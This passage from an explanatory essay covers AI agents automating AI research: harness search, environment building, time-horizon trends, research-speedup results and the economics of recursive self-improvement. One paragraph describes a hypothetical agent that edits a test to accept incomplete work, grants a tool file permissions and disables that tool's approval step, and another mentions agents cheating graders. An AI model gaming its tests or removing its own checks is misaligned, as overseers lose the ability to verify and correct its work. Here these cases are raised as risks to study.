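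A few hours of automated search can roughly match a good human team, but the earlier comparisons suggest that improving a harness adds little once nothing in it is broken.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether the search lets a model do new tasks or only makes it succeed more often on tasks it could already do. They ran Meta-Harness with small models and then repeated every task up to 128 times. They counted a model as able to do a task if at least one attempt succeeded.

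One LawBench test requires models to name the criminal charges that fit a case description. On a single attempt, a 20-billion-parameter model in its new harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model in a basic one by 16 points. The larger model was ahead from 11 attempts on. After 64 attempts, it had solved 60% of the cases, while the smaller model had solved 56% in the new harness and 53% in the basic one. The smaller model solved seven cases only with the new harness and four only with the basic one, so most of the new harness's advantage came from solving the same cases more often.

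A better harness can sometimes let a model solve a task it otherwise always fails. On a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the basic harness repeated the question in its second search, and the model never found the right page in 128 attempts. The new harness instead searched for a name that had turned up in the first search. It reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hardest questions of this kind, though, the small model did worse than a larger model in a basic harness, even with the best of the 40 harnesses from one harness search.

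Automated design also creates a new checking problem. Gertler and colleagues note that agents now write parts of their own harnesses. They imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to change files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit might look reasonable by itself, but together they remove the checks that would have shown whether the agent was improving.

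### Agents that build their own practice

Building environments and graders would be the most important job to hand over to AI systems, because it now takes much of the deliberate effort in making agents. AI already does some of this work, as in DeepSeek's synthetic tasks and Kang and colleagues' TRACE, but people designed the process in both cases.

In September 2025, Greenblatt thought AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of good environments, so an AI would need an 80% time horizon of at least 24 hours to build one. He expected AI to reach that in about three years. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes at the time.

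Naam reads a time horizon of roughly four hours for Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart in spring 2026. Reaching 24 hours would take about 2.6 more doublings, so models would get there in early 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in late 2027 if it doubles every seven.

Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks at about 16 minutes. Reaching 24 hours would take six and a half more doublings. At four months per doubling, that would happen in late 2028, about when Greenblatt expected it.

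Environment building probably falls between these two cases. A program can check that the reference solution passes, that an empty attempt fails, and that the grader gives the same result each time. Agents can also search for ways to cheat the grader, though they may miss some. It's much harder to check automatically whether a simulated expense system behaves like the one an accountant uses, as the buggy AI-written websites showed.

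Greenblatt expects the effect to grow gradually, with no sudden change when models cross the 24-hour mark, because AI systems will help people build mediocre environments faster before they can build good ones alone. But he thinks agents building their own practice environments could make progress faster than exponential, by the same mechanism as agents doing other AI research.

### Handing over the research itself

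Anthropic has reported striking results on research tasks with a fixed goal and a clear score. Before each release, the company gives its model some code that trains a small neural network and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

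The Decoder describes METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 improvements, people made the training 33 times faster. Each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work, which adds up to about 5,600 hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 and code that already included dozens of these improvements, and the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps you pick apples, because so far agents have mostly picked the low-hanging fruit. If a person can make Anthropic's test code 4 times faster in less than a day, that code still has plenty of easy improvements left.

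Anthropic also tested agents on a more open question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

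Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong step, and asked various models what they would have done. A Claude model that knew how each session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's step in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This is good evidence that newer models choose better than older ones, but poor evidence that they choose better than people, because Anthropic picked only moments when people had made mistakes.

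Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced shows its median researcher's daily use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August and $2,400 in October.

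None of this measures how much faster AI progress has become. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects that the true figure is lower, and it has found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. The fourfold estimate is compatible with that finding because, by the formula above, a fourfold speed-up of part of the work makes the whole less than twice as fast if that part is under two-thirds of the total.

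Polls of this kind are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February that relied on an earlier staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. It also thought the report had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

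### The steps that stay slow

Computing power is the clearest limit. Most of the research computing that Epoch AI studied goes into trial and error, and an agent that writes ten experiments in an hour still has to wait for the same processors as everyone else. Running agents also takes processors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Companies can buy more chips, but they need somewhere to put them, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

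Long experiments are a separate problem. If a training run takes two months, agents can shorten it only by making training more efficient. Researchers often experiment on small models to save time, but some improvements appear only at full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Agents that run thousands of small experiments could therefore miss many of the best ideas.

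Judging quality may be the slowest step to hand over to AI systems. A program can time training code, but it can't easily check whether a new evaluation measures anything useful, so METR's staff had to judge the models' designs themselves. Anthropic likewise says people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents now do this well. This is close to Greenblatt's view that trends are made of many hard-won advances, and it's a fair argument for faster progress. But those advances also took a lot of computing power, which agents can't supply.

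### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would speed up by itself, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

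They estimate the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Steady progress has therefore needed research effort to grow as fast as efficiency.

The estimate of the last factor is based on data on how models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with computing. Tripling algorithmic efficiency should add about 7 points. With people and chips held fixed, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort to keep progress from slowing, or add about 15% more effort with each point.

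Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. If Anthropic's staff really do produce four times as much now, each point raised output by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, a 7-point gain would less than double research effort, and progress would slow unless the company added people or chips.

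The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because making a researcher four times faster doesn't make the whole research process four times faster. But the 9% is an average over 16 points. If the entire gain came from the last 8, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold estimate with this one, and changing nothing else, would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough.

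In a note for METR (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They think AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing more data, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents.

Even if the loop speeds up, it may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two parts, of which AI improves only one. If the computing costs of the parts add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies A₁ and A₂ like this:

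1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The arithmetic is the same as in the 100-day project. As AI raises A₂, the total approaches A₁ and levels off there, so growth speeds up and then fades. Some parts also have hard ceilings. Code that already reaches half of a chip's possible speed can at most double in speed.

The loop could also speed up some abilities and not others. Agents that improve training code need skill at tasks with a clear score, so the loop could run on that skill alone. Agents might then become superhuman at programming and mathematics but remain mediocre at working out what a customer wants. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover something that helps more widely, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples. Learning that way would make it much easier to build agents for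 jobs that nobody has simulated.
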